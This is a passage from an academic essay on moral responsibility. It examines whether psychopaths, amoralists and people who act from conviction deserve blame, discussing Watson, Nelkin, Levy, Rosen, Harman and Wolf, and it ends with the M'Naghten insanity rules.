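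The test works only if what they feel is resentment. A man who kicks a jammed door is angry with it, but he does not think the door owed him better. Unlike such anger, resentment usually fades when the other person apologises or turns out to have acted by accident. If the amoralist tells a lodger who robbed him, "You had no right", and drops the matter after a sincere apology, he is relying on the same kind of authority that he denies the widow. If he has only ever responded by changing the locks, it is less clear whether he relies on that authority. Evidence that psychopaths react with resentment would count against the fifth step of Watson's argument.

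The dissenter accepts that he owes the widow an answer, and he has every ability that Watson requires. Her blame makes sense as the start of an argument, although he may ask why her community's demands should bind him. Hieronymi (2024) acknowledges that Strawson's view seems to entail an objectionable relativism here, but defends Strawson against the charge.

### Blaming someone who will never understand

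Stephen Morse calls psychopaths "morally colour blind". He thinks they know the facts and the rules but miss the point of morality, so moral engagement with them is impossible. Godman and Jefferson agree that people with the most severe psychopathy may not deserve blame, and they consider the evidence about the rest inconclusive. But they argue that blaming psychopaths can serve a purpose even if moral reasons never move them.

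Blame is partly meant for the other people who hear it. If the daughter condemns the theft at a residents' meeting, she reaffirms a rule that matters to everyone there, whatever the thief thinks of it. Godman and Jefferson say that the offender may still have to deserve blame in a minimal sense, which requires some understanding of the rule and the reasons behind it. They also suggest that people could condemn the behaviour without deciding whether the person is blameworthy.

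Blame may also improve how psychopaths behave. The best evidence comes from children and adolescents. Programmes that taught parents to show approval and disapproval clearly and consistently led to some improvement in children with high psychopathy scores. Godman and Jefferson add that people try harder to change when they believe they can, so treating a child as unable to change may make him less likely to improve. They acknowledge that the benefits may be limited to some young people, and that angry condemnation of the whole person may do harm.

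These findings support calm, consistent disapproval with consequences. This is close to what Strawson called training, which belongs to the objective attitude. The findings give the daughter a reason to tell the man next door that the theft was wrong and to make him repay it, though he is an adult and may no longer be able to change. They provide much less support for resenting him.

Godman and Jefferson's last reason is that we usually cannot tell who is a psychopath. A court may have a psychiatrist's report and a record of past offences, but people at work or in the street have little evidence, and psychopathic traits vary by degree. Godman and Jefferson conclude that we should err on the side of accountability. This is persuasive in the widow's case, because she doesn't know whether her neighbour is incapable of understanding her or merely greedy. If she wrongly exempts him, she gives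 up on someone who might have answered her, whereas wrongly blaming him only means that her letter achieves nothing. Wrongly imprisoning him would be a much more serious mistake, so a presumption that is reasonable for her may not be reasonable for a judge.

### Whether he deserves it

Suppose the neighbours wrongly suspect the widow's grandson of the theft. Condemning him in public would reaffirm the rule against robbing old people just as well, and might frighten him into better habits, but nobody would conclude that he deserves it. So the first two benefits that Godman and Jefferson describe can make blame useful without making it deserved. They accept this distinction, and argue that the point of blaming someone matters in addition to whether he deserves it. The argument from uncertainty does concern desert, but it only settles what the widow should assume until she knows more.

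In Strawson's lecture, an imagined critic complains that social benefits are not even "the right sort of basis" for blame. Strawson agrees that someone who mentions only these benefits has left out something vital. McGeer (2014) nevertheless reads him as a consequentialist, which usually means someone who judges practices by their effects. The two ideas are compatible if the reasons for having a practice differ from the reasons for judgments made within it. A football league may exist because people enjoy watching it, but a referee cannot award a goal because the crowd would enjoy one. Similarly, human life might be poorer if nobody ever blamed anyone, which would be a reason to keep the practice but would not show that a particular person deserves blame.

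If the man next door cannot recognise the widow's standing to make demands, Watson's theory exempts him, even if blaming him would do a lot of good. Anyone who thinks he still deserves her resentment must deny that resentment is a demand he has to be able to understand, and argue that the contempt he showed her is enough for him to deserve it.

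## Blame for the attitude an act expresses

The man next door knew that emptying the widow's account would frighten her and leave her in a cold house. He did it anyway, so he treated her fear and the cold as no reason to stop. Some philosophers think she can resent him for that judgement alone, whether or not he could have judged better or could ever understand her letter.

T. M. Scanlon defended this view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Talbert has since developed it, as has Angela Smith (not Michael Smith, who defended internalism) in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the view attributionism, because it holds that others may hold a person accountable for any act attributable to that person. Attributionists blame people whose characters formed in terrible circumstances, and people who could not see that they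 were doing wrong.

Some attributionists describe blame as a protest, and a protest may make sense even when its target cannot understand it. When the widow says "You had no right," she could be refusing to accept the thief's view of what she is worth.

### What we can ask people to justify

Smith argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Someone is answerable for something if it makes sense, at least in principle, to ask him to justify it. We can ask people to justify what they do, what they feel and much of what they overlook, but not their height or heartbeat, which don't reflect their judgements about what matters. In *Answerability without Answers*, Hubbs (2013) gives an example: if he destroys your couch, you can sensibly ask him for a justification, but if your puppy destroys it, you can only be angry and train the puppy.

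Shoemaker agreed that people are answerable for their judgements but thought accountability was something more. He illustrated the difference with two stories about a married couple, George and Martha. In one, George ignores Martha's hints and gives her carnations, her least favourite flowers, every anniversary, and she is quietly disappointed. In the other, she discovers that he has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thought George was only answerable for the carnations but accountable for the affairs. Smith replied that George is responsible in the same way both times and that the affairs are simply a worse failing. She argued that if Martha lost her temper over the carnations, nothing about George would have changed.

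Smith is persuasive about George, who could understand either complaint. The example doesn't settle what to say about a husband who could understand neither.

Another of her examples is closer to the psychopath's case. Joe fails to visit a friend in hospital after a terrible accident, and we call him a coward, but we take the word back when we learn that he has severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. Smith thinks we do this because Joe is not answerable for the attitudes that kept him away. She could argue that a diagnosis of psychopathy would not have the same effect, because a compulsion breaks the connection between what a person judges and what he does, whereas the man next door did exactly what he judged worth doing.

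### Failing to see a reason

Scanlon wrote that a person who cannot see why injuring me should count against an action "still holds that this doesn't count against it". For Scanlon, this inability explains the psychopath's judgement, but the psychopath still makes that judgement and has still "ignored or flouted" what he owes to other people.

Levy (2005), in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, objects that people cannot flout a requirement they don't understand. In his view, a psychopath who injures someone challenges that person's moral standing only in the sense that a tsunami does. Levy thinks we can call the psychopath bad without blaming him, and that attributionists wrongly equate the two.

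Pity, or doubts about whether psychopaths are ill, may confuse our reactions to them. The example of a healthy alien avoids this problem. *Accountability, Aliens, and Psychopaths* (Talbert 2012) discusses both aliens and psychopaths in reply to Shoemaker. Suppose a rational alien has learned our languages and laws but cannot see human pain as a reason for anything. It breaks a man's arm to find out how the elbow works, knowing this will hurt him. An attributionist would say that the man can resent the alien, because it considered its reasons and gave his pain no weight. On Levy's view, the alien is dangerous but does not grasp what it owes the man.

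Levy compares the alien to people walking on grass. Suppose that plants can be harmed, and that this is a moral reason not to tread on them. People would then do harm whenever they crossed a lawn, but Levy thinks they would not be to blame. The comparison is imperfect because the walkers don't know that they are harming the grass, while the alien knows that the man is in pain. In Baxter's terms, the walkers are oblivious and the alien is impervious. A closer parallel would be people who had learned that grass suffers but could not see why that mattered, and it is much less obvious that they would be blameless.

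Levy also questions why attributionists treat a psychopath's moral views differently from his height, when he controls neither. Scanlon and Smith answer that a rational being's attitudes are the kind of thing that responds to reasons, even if this particular person cannot change his. Levy argues that, by the same reasoning, Martians who could control their height by their judgements could blame us for being short. But our height expresses no judgement of ours, whereas the thief's low opinion of the widow's interests guided what he did with her money.

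Another of Levy's examples is harder to answer. Scanlon held that if brain damage changes someone's character, we can attribute his new attitudes to him if the change is permanent and he does not reject them, but not if it is temporary. Levy imagines a neuroscientist who makes a man cruel by removing some of his brain tissue, which she keeps in her fridge. If she can put it back, whether he is to blame for being cruel today depends on whether she does so tomorrow. It is hard to believe that blame could depend on this, or on whether the fridge keeps the tissue usable. An attributionist could avoid this result by attributing even temporary attitudes to the man, but would then have to blame people for what they do during a brief mental illness.

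### Nelkin's case against calling psychopaths cruel

In 2015 Dana Nelkin argued that the psychopath is not even cruel. Talbert's 2021 reply quotes her argument at length. Nelkin grants that the psychopath can judge that your pain is no reason to stop. But she argues that he cannot judge that your moral standing is not a good enough reason, because he doesn't understand moral standing. He therefore lacks respect for you, but Nelkin thinks this falls well short of disrespect. Similarly, a toddler who talks through a funeral shows no respect for the dead, but nobody would accuse her of contempt.

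She supports this with Psychlops, Watson's creature that can judge only what is worth eating. If it eats you, its conduct implies that your death does not matter, but Watson thinks it is merely ferocious because it is too simple to be malicious.

Watson did not think this made psychopaths incapable of malice, since they live among us as colleagues and relatives, and some enjoy causing pain. Nelkin replies that none of this amounts to ill will in someone who cannot see other people's interests as reasons. Talbert agrees with Watson, because psychopaths make judgements about reasons in every part of life.

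Psychlops seems importantly different from the man next door because it never considers whether your death matters. We read that judgement into its behaviour. The man can consider whether the widow's fear is a reason to stop and decide that it is not. He doesn't need to understand morality to decide this, and it is reasonable for her to take his decision personally.

### A psychopath who likes making people happy

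Nelkin's next argument concerns a psychopath who enjoys beer, cigarettes, car chases and the sight of other people having a good time. He may even enjoy being the cause of their pleasure, but he doesn't see their interests as reasons to do anything. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. This man is not kind, because he does nothing for anyone else's sake.
2. Kindness and cruelty are symmetrical, so if kindness requires an ability to see other people's interests as reasons, cruelty requires a similar moral ability.
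3. The ordinary psychopath lacks that ability.
4. So he is not cruel, even if he enjoys causing pain.

Kimberly Ferzan, who reviewed Nelkin's paper for Jotwell, found this its most compelling argument. Talbert first questions the example, suggesting that we might feel differently about a psychopath who enjoyed poetry, opera and a glass of wine with dinner, and who liked giving other people the same pleasures. He would not love the people he helped, but we ask less of strangers than of those close to us. When a stranger does us a favour and says, "No need to thank me; it was my pleasure," we may believe him and still be grateful. Talbert argues that if this psychopath is close enough to being kind to warrant something like gratitude, the other psychopath is close enough to being cruel to warrant something like resentment.

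The second step is also doubtful. Nelkin admits that she isn't sure what the cruel equivalent of acting for someone's sake is. The most natural candidate is wanting someone to suffer, and a person can want that without any view about the victim's moral standing. A boy who pulls the legs off spiders because he likes to watch them struggle is cruel even if he would stop once he got bored, whereas a man who visits his grandmother only while she amuses him is not kind. Cruelty may therefore require less than kindness does.

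Talbert also argues that, even if cruelty requires moral understanding, resentment may consist in the thought that someone has deliberately, and without justification, treated me as I did not deserve. That thought can be true of a psychopath. Talbert proposes that if resentment also includes the thought that he could have recognised my claim, a closely related emotion would still be fitting.

This makes the disagreement partly about words. Nelkin could accept that the widow's anger is fitting but deny that it is resentment. Nelkin and Talbert would still disagree about what the anger entitles the widow to do. If she may only express it and keep away from him, Nelkin has conceded little. If the anger also entitles her to make him suffer because he deserves to, Talbert needs to show that the related emotion can justify this.

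### The capacity to understand and actual understanding

Nelkin gives a different verdict on an incorrigible slave owner, who can no longer be brought to recognise the moral demands of the people he enslaves. Critics of Watson use this example because the enslaved people would surely hold him accountable as well as think him wicked. According to Ferzan, Nelkin answers that the slave owner is not accountable if he truly cannot grasp their demands, but that we can still attribute the wrong to his character because, unlike the psychopath, he has a capacity to appreciate moral demands. Presumably this capacity is general, so he can see that he must not cheat a neighbour and that his own children's pain is a reason to comfort them, even though he cannot see the people he enslaves in the same way.

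Talbert's most serious objection to Nelkin is that an unused capacity to recognise wrongdoing cannot explain why one wrongdoer deserves resentment and another does not. He compares two people who injure you because it helps them get what they want, without stopping to ask whether this is justified. One could have recognised that it was wrong, while the other is a psychopath who could not. They know the same facts about what they are doing to you and act from the same motives. Talbert doubts that you could have reason to resent only one of them.

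Nelkin explains the moral difference by saying that a vice such as cruelty involves being "aware of something and still" not caring. But the person who could have recognised the wrong was not aware of it either. Talbert concludes that Nelkin's argument requires actual moral understanding, which would excuse many people whom we ordinarily blame. For example, a landlord who takes a month to mend an elderly tenant's boiler isn't defying her moral claim if it never crosses his mind that he is wronging her.

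Some philosophers accept a conclusion like this. Gideon Rosen argues that people are to blame for a wrong only if they knew it was wrong, or if their ignorance resulted from something they did knowing it was wrong. He adds that we can rarely be confident that anyone meets this condition. Nelkin presumably wants to blame more people than Rosen does.

The objection is strong against Nelkin's account of cruelty but weaker against the claim that responsibility requires moral competence. On the theory she developed with Brink, the landlord had a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing and failed to take it. His unused capacity would matter because it made blaming him fair, even if it did not make his neglect crueller. The slave owner is a harder case for her because his general capacity could never have led him to recognise the claims of the people he enslaved. It is therefore unclear why having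 that capacity should make his treatment of them more vicious than a psychopath's.

### Levy's arguments from content

In his later paper on psychopaths and blame, Levy approaches attributionism differently. He supposes that blame should at least partly depend on the attitudes an act expresses, then argues that a psychopath's acts express less than they seem to. The content of an act depends on what the agent intends and on which facts he is aware of and treats as potentially relevant. Following the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, Levy holds that an act has the most moral content when the agent acts on moral reasons, less when he knows of moral reasons and disregards them, and least when he doesn't register them even as something to disregard.

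Levy's first argument is that the psychopath is usually in the lowest category. He may know that he is causing distress, but he has never seen it as a moral reason, so he does not disregard it as one. If he lived in a slave-owning society and ignored the rule that everyone must help to catch runaways, he would not be defying morality. Levy argues that the psychopath sees no difference between breaking that rule and breaking a rule against theft or violence, and that his ignorance seems to excuse him in both cases.

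The runaway example gives this argument less support than it appears to. Refusing to hunt a slave is not wrong, so the psychopath needs no excuse for it. The two cases also differ from his point of view, since he knows that robbing the widow will leave her frightened and cold. An attributionist can blame him for giving that no weight, whatever he thinks about rules.

Levy's second argument concerns mental time travel, the ability to relive one's own past and imagine oneself in the future. He argues as follows:

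1. Persons have plans and projects that give shape to their lives, and the distinctive wrong of harming a person lies in disrupting them.
2. Someone who is poor at mental time travel probably has an incomplete grasp of what it is to have such plans.
3. Some psychopaths are poor at mental time travel.
4. So they cannot fully intend the harm that only a person can suffer, and they deserve less blame for causing it.

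Levy thinks such a psychopath can intend to hurt someone only as other people intend to hurt an animal. He mentions a man in prison who planned to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, but had no qualifications for any of them. Another man robbed vulnerable elderly women and said they had "got their money's worth" from his attentions. A third felt no worse about his victims than about squashing a bug.

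These remarks suggest callousness, but they don't show that the men failed to understand what a plan is. A con man has a motive to play down what his victims lost. Some of the experimental evidence is also indirect. Psychopaths remember emotional material less well than other people, but this could be because it affects them less. A study that linked feeling stuck in the present to a callous and manipulative style did not focus on psychopaths. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the second step. A woman with severe amnesia might be unable to relive last year or imagine the next, yet still know that robbing a pensioner will spoil her retirement.

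### Harming someone because she will suffer

Levy's arguments apply best to instrumental violence, in which the victim's suffering is a side effect of getting something else. He says psychopaths are unusually prone to it. But suppose the man next door wants the widow to suffer. He waits until she has paid a deposit on a trip to see her sister in Canada, then takes the money so that he can watch her cancel the trip.

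Her distress is now the purpose of the act, so by Levy's own definition it is part of the content of the man's intention. Levy could still reply that the man doesn't see her distress as a moral reason against the theft. But someone who tortures a dog because he likes to hear it howl deserves a great deal of blame, even if he has never thought about the dog's moral status. If the man intends for the widow what a torturer intends for a dog, that intention should be enough to justify her resentment.

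The argument about mental time travel excuses this man even less. He timed the loss to spoil her trip, so he understood that she had planned it and was looking forward to it. He also carried out his own plan over several weeks, and Levy allows that higher-functioning psychopaths, who can pursue plans over time, may have little or no excuse of this kind. Levy's argument better fits someone who punches a stranger outside a pub on a whim because he enjoys seeing people frightened. That man intends the fear and the pain, but may not think of the job interview the stranger will miss the next morning. Levy gives a reason to blame him less for the missed interview, but not for the punch.

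### What each view implies for the amoralist

The three positions give different verdicts on the idealised psychopath but come much closer together on the amoralist:

| | Idealised psychopath | Incorrigible slave owner | Amoralist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanlon, Smith and Talbert | Cruel and accountable | Cruel and accountable | Cruel and accountable |
| Watson | Cruel but not accountable | Cruel but not accountable, if he cannot grasp the demand | Cruel, and accountable if he can recognise the widow's standing |
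| Nelkin | Neither cruel nor accountable | His wrong reflects a bad character, but he is not accountable | Cruel and accountable, if he grasps the reason he rejects |

The amoralist seems to be a clear example of the indifference Nelkin describes, because he understands why other people would leave the widow's money alone but does not care.

Nelkin says the psychopath fails to understand that other people's interests are reasons in their own right. The amoralist denies that the widow's interests are a reason *for him*. If denying this meant failing to understand it, Nelkin would also have to excuse the amoralist, who could then escape blame by being thoroughly indifferent. More plausibly, he can understand the claim and still reject it, as a juror can follow a barrister's argument and vote against her side.

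Levy's arguments don't excuse the amoralist either, because he knows what it is like to be frightened and knows that the widow was relying on the £11,000 for the rest of her life.

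## Offenders who live by a different moral code

The dissenter, who gave the widow's £11,000 to a family facing eviction, has all the abilities that Watson and Nelkin find missing in the psychopath. He rejects private property and thinks he did the right thing. If he is wrong, he may still have an excuse, because people do not choose their convictions in the way they choose to steal.

It may matter how the thief came by his views. Suppose he grew up believing in property, like everyone else in his street, but gave up the belief after reading and arguing about it. This convert knows why people condemn the theft and thinks they are mistaken. Suppose instead that his parents raised him on a remote commune where nobody owned anything, and that at thirty he moved next door to the widow. He has learned what his neighbours call stealing, but he has never felt bound by their rule against it.

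### The dictator's son

In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, Susan Wolf (1987) describes the best-known example of someone whose upbringing gave him the wrong values. JoJo is the favourite son of Jo the First, the sadistic dictator of a small country. He spends his childhood at his father's side, admires him, and grows up to send people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody forces him to do this, and when he asks himself whether he really wants to be this sort of person, his answer is an emphatic yes.

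Wolf uses the example against theories that hold people responsible for an act if their desires govern the act and their deepest values govern those desires. JoJo meets both conditions, but Wolf doubts that he is responsible, because it is unclear whether anyone with his childhood could have turned out differently. She rejects the idea that responsible people must create their own values, since nobody can do that, and people with good values had no more control over their upbringing than JoJo had over his. Instead, she adds a condition of sanity. A sane person, in her sense, can tell right from wrong and appreciate the world for what it is. JoJo has no mental illness, but his upbringing left him without this ability. Wolf says the same, to a lesser degree, of Nazis, slaveholders and male chauvinists whose societies misled them, and she considers them not fully responsible.

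Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, report that their students needed a good deal of coaching before they shared Wolf's doubt. So they ran a survey in which students rated JoJo's blameworthiness from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Those who read only that he was a sadistic dictator gave him an average of 5.8. Those who also read about his childhood, in a country cut off from the outside world, gave him 4.77, which is lower but still above 4, or "somewhat blameworthy". This result is a problem for Wolf because she relied on her readers' intuitions. It is weaker evidence against her theory, because the students in class had resisted her verdict mainly by doubting that anyone could fail to see that torture is wrong. Any respondents who shared that doubt were not judging the case Wolf had in mind, in which JoJo is unable to see this.

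Faraci and Shoemaker also describe a JoJo who spends a year in a developed country when he is 21. He sees leaders there treat people with respect because they value those people's lives, then goes home and tortures as before. He now knows that other people have different values, but Wolf's condition is about whether he can appreciate those values. She could still excuse him if the year abroad only puzzled him. If it gave him a moment of doubt that he dismissed, he had that ability and did not use it.

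The man from the commune has a weaker excuse than either version of JoJo. He already sees hunger and homelessness as reasons to act, so he can recognise the widow's cold house as a reason too without a new moral sense. Agule (2017), in *Responsibility, Reasons-responsiveness, and History*, argues that someone's past matters only as a cause or as evidence of what he could recognise and do when he acted. On that view, the man's childhood on the commune excuses him only if it left him unable to see what he was doing to her.

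### Does moral ignorance excuse?

Wolf excuses people who could not have known better. Gideon Rosen would also excuse many who could. He starts from ordinary mistakes of fact. Anne spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee, thinking it is sugar. If she is not to blame for her mistake, she is not to blame for poisoning him. Rosen (2003), in *Culpability and Ignorance*, argues that the same principle covers mistakes about right and wrong. Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, sets out the fuller argument that he published a year later, which runs roughly as follows:

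1. Anyone who does wrong either knows at the time that he should act differently, or acts from ignorance.
2. Someone who acts from ignorance is to blame only if he is to blame for being ignorant.
3. He is to blame for being ignorant only if he is to blame for some earlier carelessness about his beliefs, such as failing to ask a question or to stop and think.
4. That carelessness was also either knowing or ignorant, so the same test applies to it.
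5. So blame always goes back to something the person did while knowing that he should not.

Michael Zimmerman had defended a similar conclusion in 1997.

In *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, a set of draft notes, Rosen (1999) describes a Sumerian lord who buys and sells slaves. Nobody the lord knows has ever objected to slavery on principle, and Rosen thinks it would take "a moral genius" to see through it. Another example is an American father in 1952 who saves for his sons' education but not his daughters'. Both men act wrongly, but Rosen doubts that either is to blame, because neither neglected any duty to find out. He compares them to a careful hiker who trespasses on unmarked land. The hiker could have checked the property records, but ordinary care does not require it.

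Holly Smith (1983) identified a further disagreement about people who *are* to blame for their ignorance. Their ignorance might not excuse what they go on to do, might partly excuse it, or might excuse it completely and leave them to blame only for the original carelessness. Goodrich defends the view that it is a partial excuse. So even if the convert should have thought harder before he stole, it would not follow that he deserves the same blame as a thief who knew he was doing wrong.

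### Ignorance in someone who has heard the objections

The convert counts as ignorant under Rosen's argument, even though he could explain the case for the widow's property rights better than she could. The argument requires only that he does not know the theft is wrong, and someone can hear every argument for a conclusion without coming to know it. A juror, for example, can follow all the evidence and still vote to acquit a guilty man. Rosen applies his argument to people like this. He thinks that if President Truman was wrong to bomb Hiroshima, but ordered it after carefully reviewing the moral considerations on both sides, Truman was not to blame.

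Still, a man who knows that the whole street would condemn his act has had a warning. Rosen excuses the Sumerian lord partly because nobody had given him the case against slavery. He says it would be different if that case had been "staring him in the face", and contrasts the lord with Thomas Jefferson. The man from the commune could claim to be like the lord while he lived there, but not after years as the widow's neighbour, and the convert could never claim it. Both can be excused only if they took the objections seriously.

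To be excused, they must also have been confident that they were doing nothing wrong. Harman imagines Alice, who thinks a spoon is equally likely to hold sugar or cyanide and stirs its contents into Bob's coffee anyway. Alice does not know that it is cyanide, but nobody would excuse her. Harman concludes that ignorance alone does not excuse, and that at most a false belief does. Likewise, if the convert thought there was an even chance that he was wronging the widow in what he did with her savings, his uncertainty does not excuse him.

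Rosen's notes extend the argument to someone much closer to the amoralist. In his example, you have waited twenty minutes for a taxi with two children when a stranger, Bonnie, elbows you aside and takes it. She later tells you that she knew she had no right to the taxi, but did not much care about you or about doing what is right. Rosen suggests that Bonnie was still ignorant, because she did not know how much your rights and welfare matter. He then supposes that a virus had changed her sense of what counts as a reason, and that since recovering she has considered the arguments for morality from Plato to Kant and found them all unconvincing. In that case, Rosen thinks, you should not blame her.

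If this is correct, the amoralist also has an excuse, unless he is to blame for becoming an amoralist. Rosen calls the suggestion "highly tendentious", and in 2003 he still proposed it only tentatively. The suggestion is weak because it treats not caring about someone as a mistake about how much she matters. When Bonnie says that she knew and did not care, she admits what you resent. Calling this ignorance excuses her only if ignorance of this kind is an excuse, and Rosen has to show that it is.

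### Can a moral belief be blameworthy?

Harman thinks Rosen's argument would excuse far too many people. She describes a man who grew up in a Mafia family and believes he owes loyalty to the family business and nothing to anyone else. He kills a shopkeeper who won't pay for protection. He knows most people would call this murder, but thinks they have been tricked into a false sense of duty. He may have thought about morality as carefully as anyone could expect. If so, he would be blameless on Rosen's view, which Harman finds deeply implausible.

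She proposes that people have a moral obligation to believe the moral truths that bear on their actions. They can be blameworthy for failing to believe them even if they reasoned carefully and had no motive to deceive themselves. To explain this, she suggests building on Nomy Arpaly's view that an act is blameworthy when it results from caring too little about what matters morally. Believing that an act is wrong because it hurts someone is one way of caring about that person's pain. The Mafia son's belief that he owes the shopkeeper nothing is therefore part of his disregard for the man and cannot excuse it.

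Harman also explains Anne's innocence differently. Nothing in Anne's mind could justify blaming her, since she has no idea that she is poisoning anyone or even risking it, whereas the slaveholder knows that he is enslaving people. Rosen therefore needs a reason beyond Anne's case to treat the two alike. This is the most persuasive part of Harman's reply, but it only removes Rosen's support for excusing moral ignorance. Her own view rests on the judgement that people like the Mafia son are to blame, which Rosen would reject. She also accepts an awkward consequence of her view, which she calls moral bad luck, that someone could be to blame for a belief his evidence supported.

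Both dissenters know what they are taking and from whom, so on Harman's view they are not fully excused. But they may deserve less blame than the Mafia son, who gives the shopkeeper's life no weight. If the convert thought hard about the widow's cold house and judged that the family's eviction was worse, he cared about the right things but weighed them badly. If he dismissed her suffering because she owned property, his politics made him callous.

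### Choosing not to know

Michele Moody-Adams objected in 1994 to excusing people because their culture taught them that a wrong was permissible. She argued that much of their ignorance is *affected*: they choose not to know something important that they could easily find out. Slaveholders lived comfortably off their slaves, so they had a motive not to ask whether slavery was wrong. A person may avoid such a question without being fully aware of it, and then his avoidance does not begin with an act he knows to be wrong. Moody-Adams would still blame him, which Rosen's argument does not allow. Freedman, in *Knowing Better*, likewise argues that motivated ignorance can be culpable without being wilful. In her view, it is culpable because it protects some people's advantages at the expense of others.

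*Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (FitzPatrick 2008) traces some ignorance to vices such as arrogance and laziness. FitzPatrick's example is Mr Potter, the ruthless businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who thinks his methods are merely aggressive. According to Harman, FitzPatrick argues that Potter must have thought badly, because business ethics is not hard enough for a careful person to get so wrong. Harman would blame Potter too, but replies that most moral questions are hard and that businesspeople can defend ruthless practices sincerely and at length.

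In *Culture and Responsibility*, Paul Benson accepts that affected ignorance is common but denies that it explains every case. Aristotle owned slaves and had every reason not to question slavery, yet he examined it, considered objections, and still concluded that some slavery was natural. Benson thinks it at least as likely that Aristotle could not see the wrong as that he refused to. Greek society obscured the evidence, since a man who never worked beside slaves would rarely see what they were capable of.

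Benson's better example is a Greek slave who thinks slavery is justified. This man also has reasons not to question slavery, since he would gain little by doing so. But his upbringing gave him no way to think of slavery as something people could change, so Benson finds it much less plausible that he is choosing not to know. Benson argues that the main issue is whether others could fairly expect him to know better, rather than whether he was strictly unable to.

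On that test, the man from the commune had a strong excuse when he arrived, but it was weak after he had listened to the widow for a few years. The charge of affected ignorance doesn't easily fit the convert. He has considered what his neighbours believe, and he gave the money away, so he had no financial reason to deceive himself. He may have had other reasons, such as the admiration of his friends or the pleasure of feeling braver than people who only talk about injustice.

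### Who may put him on trial

Gustav Radbruch, a legal philosopher who served as Germany's justice minister in the early 1920s, proposed a separate category for offenders who acted from conviction. His 1922 draft criminal code covered people whose decisive motive was that they believed their moral, religious or political convictions obliged them to act. They would have spent as long in custody as other offenders, but in a form of detention without the dishonour of prison. Radbruch thought that a state which does not claim to know the one true morality may restrain such people as opponents, but should not treat them as morally inferior. The draft never became law. It would have covered pacifists, but sincere offenders can also do serious harm to their victims, and it would equally have covered nationalists like those who murdered Germany's foreign minister, Walther Rathenau, that same year.

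States are more willing to accommodate some other dissenters. When Britain introduced conscription in 1916, it let men apply to a tribunal for exemption on grounds of conscience. A conscientious objector asks not to take part in something he thinks wrong, while someone who commits civil disobedience breaks the law to change it. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), required that acts of civil disobedience be public and non-violent, and that those who commit them accept the legal consequences. The thief fits neither category, because he did more than refuse to take part and he emptied the account in secret.

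The philosopher Antony Duff asks whether the state is entitled to try him at all. For Duff, a criminal trial calls a citizen to answer to fellow citizens for a public wrong. A community that has persistently shut someone out of the rights and benefits of membership may lose its standing to call him to account. Suppose officials had wrongly evicted the thief as a child, and the police had ignored every crime he reported. He could admit that he had wronged the widow and still object to answering to the community that had treated him this way. The title of one of Duff's articles summarizes the plea: "I Might Be Guilty, But You Can't Try Me". The plea challenges the court's standing, so it neither excuses nor justifies the theft. It is not available to a convert with a vote and a good job, who has rejected his community's code without being shut out by the community.

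An obvious reply is that the widow's claim does not depend on whether the thief belongs to her community. A tourist who emptied her account would wrong her just as much. Duff can agree, since he questions only who may demand an answer on her behalf. But if the court refuses to hear the case, she loses her remedy because of what officials did to someone else, and she may have suffered from the same neglect herself. Duff has suggested that the state could avoid this by showing that it is ready to answer for its own wrongs to the defendant. This would protect both the widow and the defendant if the state did more than apologise.

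### If the dissenter is right

All these excuses apply only if the dissenter did wrong. In 1850 the United States Congress passed a law under which anyone who hid a runaway slave faced a fine of up to $1,000 and six months in prison. A farmer who hid one anyway knew the law and knew that many of his neighbours thought he was robbing the slave's owner. He needed no excuse, because he was right and the shared code was wrong. He should have been insulted if a well-meaning lawyer had pleaded that his religious upbringing left him unable to appreciate other people's property rights. In Brink's formula, his wrongdoing was zero, so it does not matter how responsible he was. A court could still convict him, since a moral justification is not always a legal one.

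So people who disagree about whether an act was wrong will also disagree about whether it needs an excuse. Harman accepts that this applies to her own examples. She considers an abortion opponent who shouts at women outside a clinic blameworthy, for instance, but adds that if abortion is in fact wrong, the blame falls instead on doctors who perform it believing it is permissible. Rosen's view would allow people to withhold blame from careful people on both sides without first deciding who is right. This is attractive in a deeply divided society, but it leaves open whether the farmer should have hidden the runaway.

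The thief next door would find it harder than the farmer to show that he was right. Even someone who shares his general view of property might ask why an eighty-four-year-old should lose all her savings to pay a stranger's rent. If he was right that the family had a claim on somebody's money but wrong that they had a claim on hers, his justification would fail, and whether he had an excuse would depend on how he came to make that mistake.

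## Insanity law: what the accused must know, and by whose standard

A defendant can have a severe mental illness and still be legally sane. In many countries, the insanity defence depends on whether he knew that what he was doing was wrong. Judges have disagreed for almost two centuries about what it takes to know this, and about whose standard of right and wrong he has to know.

### What the defence has to show

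In 1843 Daniel M'Naghten, who believed the Tories were persecuting him, fatally shot the prime minister's private secretary, and a jury acquitted him on the ground of insanity. The House of Lords then asked the judges to state the law. Their answers, the M'Naghten rules, still govern the defence in England. Lord Burnett set them out in the Court of Appeal's *R v Keal* (2022). To use the defence, the accused must have had "such a defect of reason, from disease of the mind" that he did not know what he was doing, or did not know that it was wrong.

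The defence therefore has three parts: a mental disorder, a failure of understanding it caused, and what the accused failed to understand. A man who strangles his brother believing he is wringing out a towel does not understand what he is doing. The man next door knew he was moving the widow's money, so the defence could help him only if he did not know this was wrong.

Brink compares the M'Naghten rules with two American tests. One is from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 for states to copy. The other is the narrower federal test, which Congress adopted after a jury in 1982 acquitted John Hinckley of trying to murder President Reagan.

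| | M'Naghten rules | Model Penal Code | US federal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | He did not "know" what he was doing or that it was wrong | He could not "appreciate" that his conduct was criminal or wrongful | He was "unable to appreciate" what he was doing or that it was wrongful |
| Degree of incapacity | Total, on the traditional reading | He lacked "substantial capacity" | Total, as the result of a "severe" disorder |
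| Loss of control | No defence | A defence | No defence |

Brink counted 52 per cent of states in 2013 as using a test of understanding alone, and 40 per cent as also excusing people who could not control their conduct. In keeping with his theory of fair opportunity, he prefers tests of ability to tests of actual knowledge. The difference also affects what an expert can tell a jury. One psychiatrist at Keal's trial said he could judge whether Keal was capable of telling right from wrong, but not whether he had done so.

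### Knowing that it is wrong and being unable to stop

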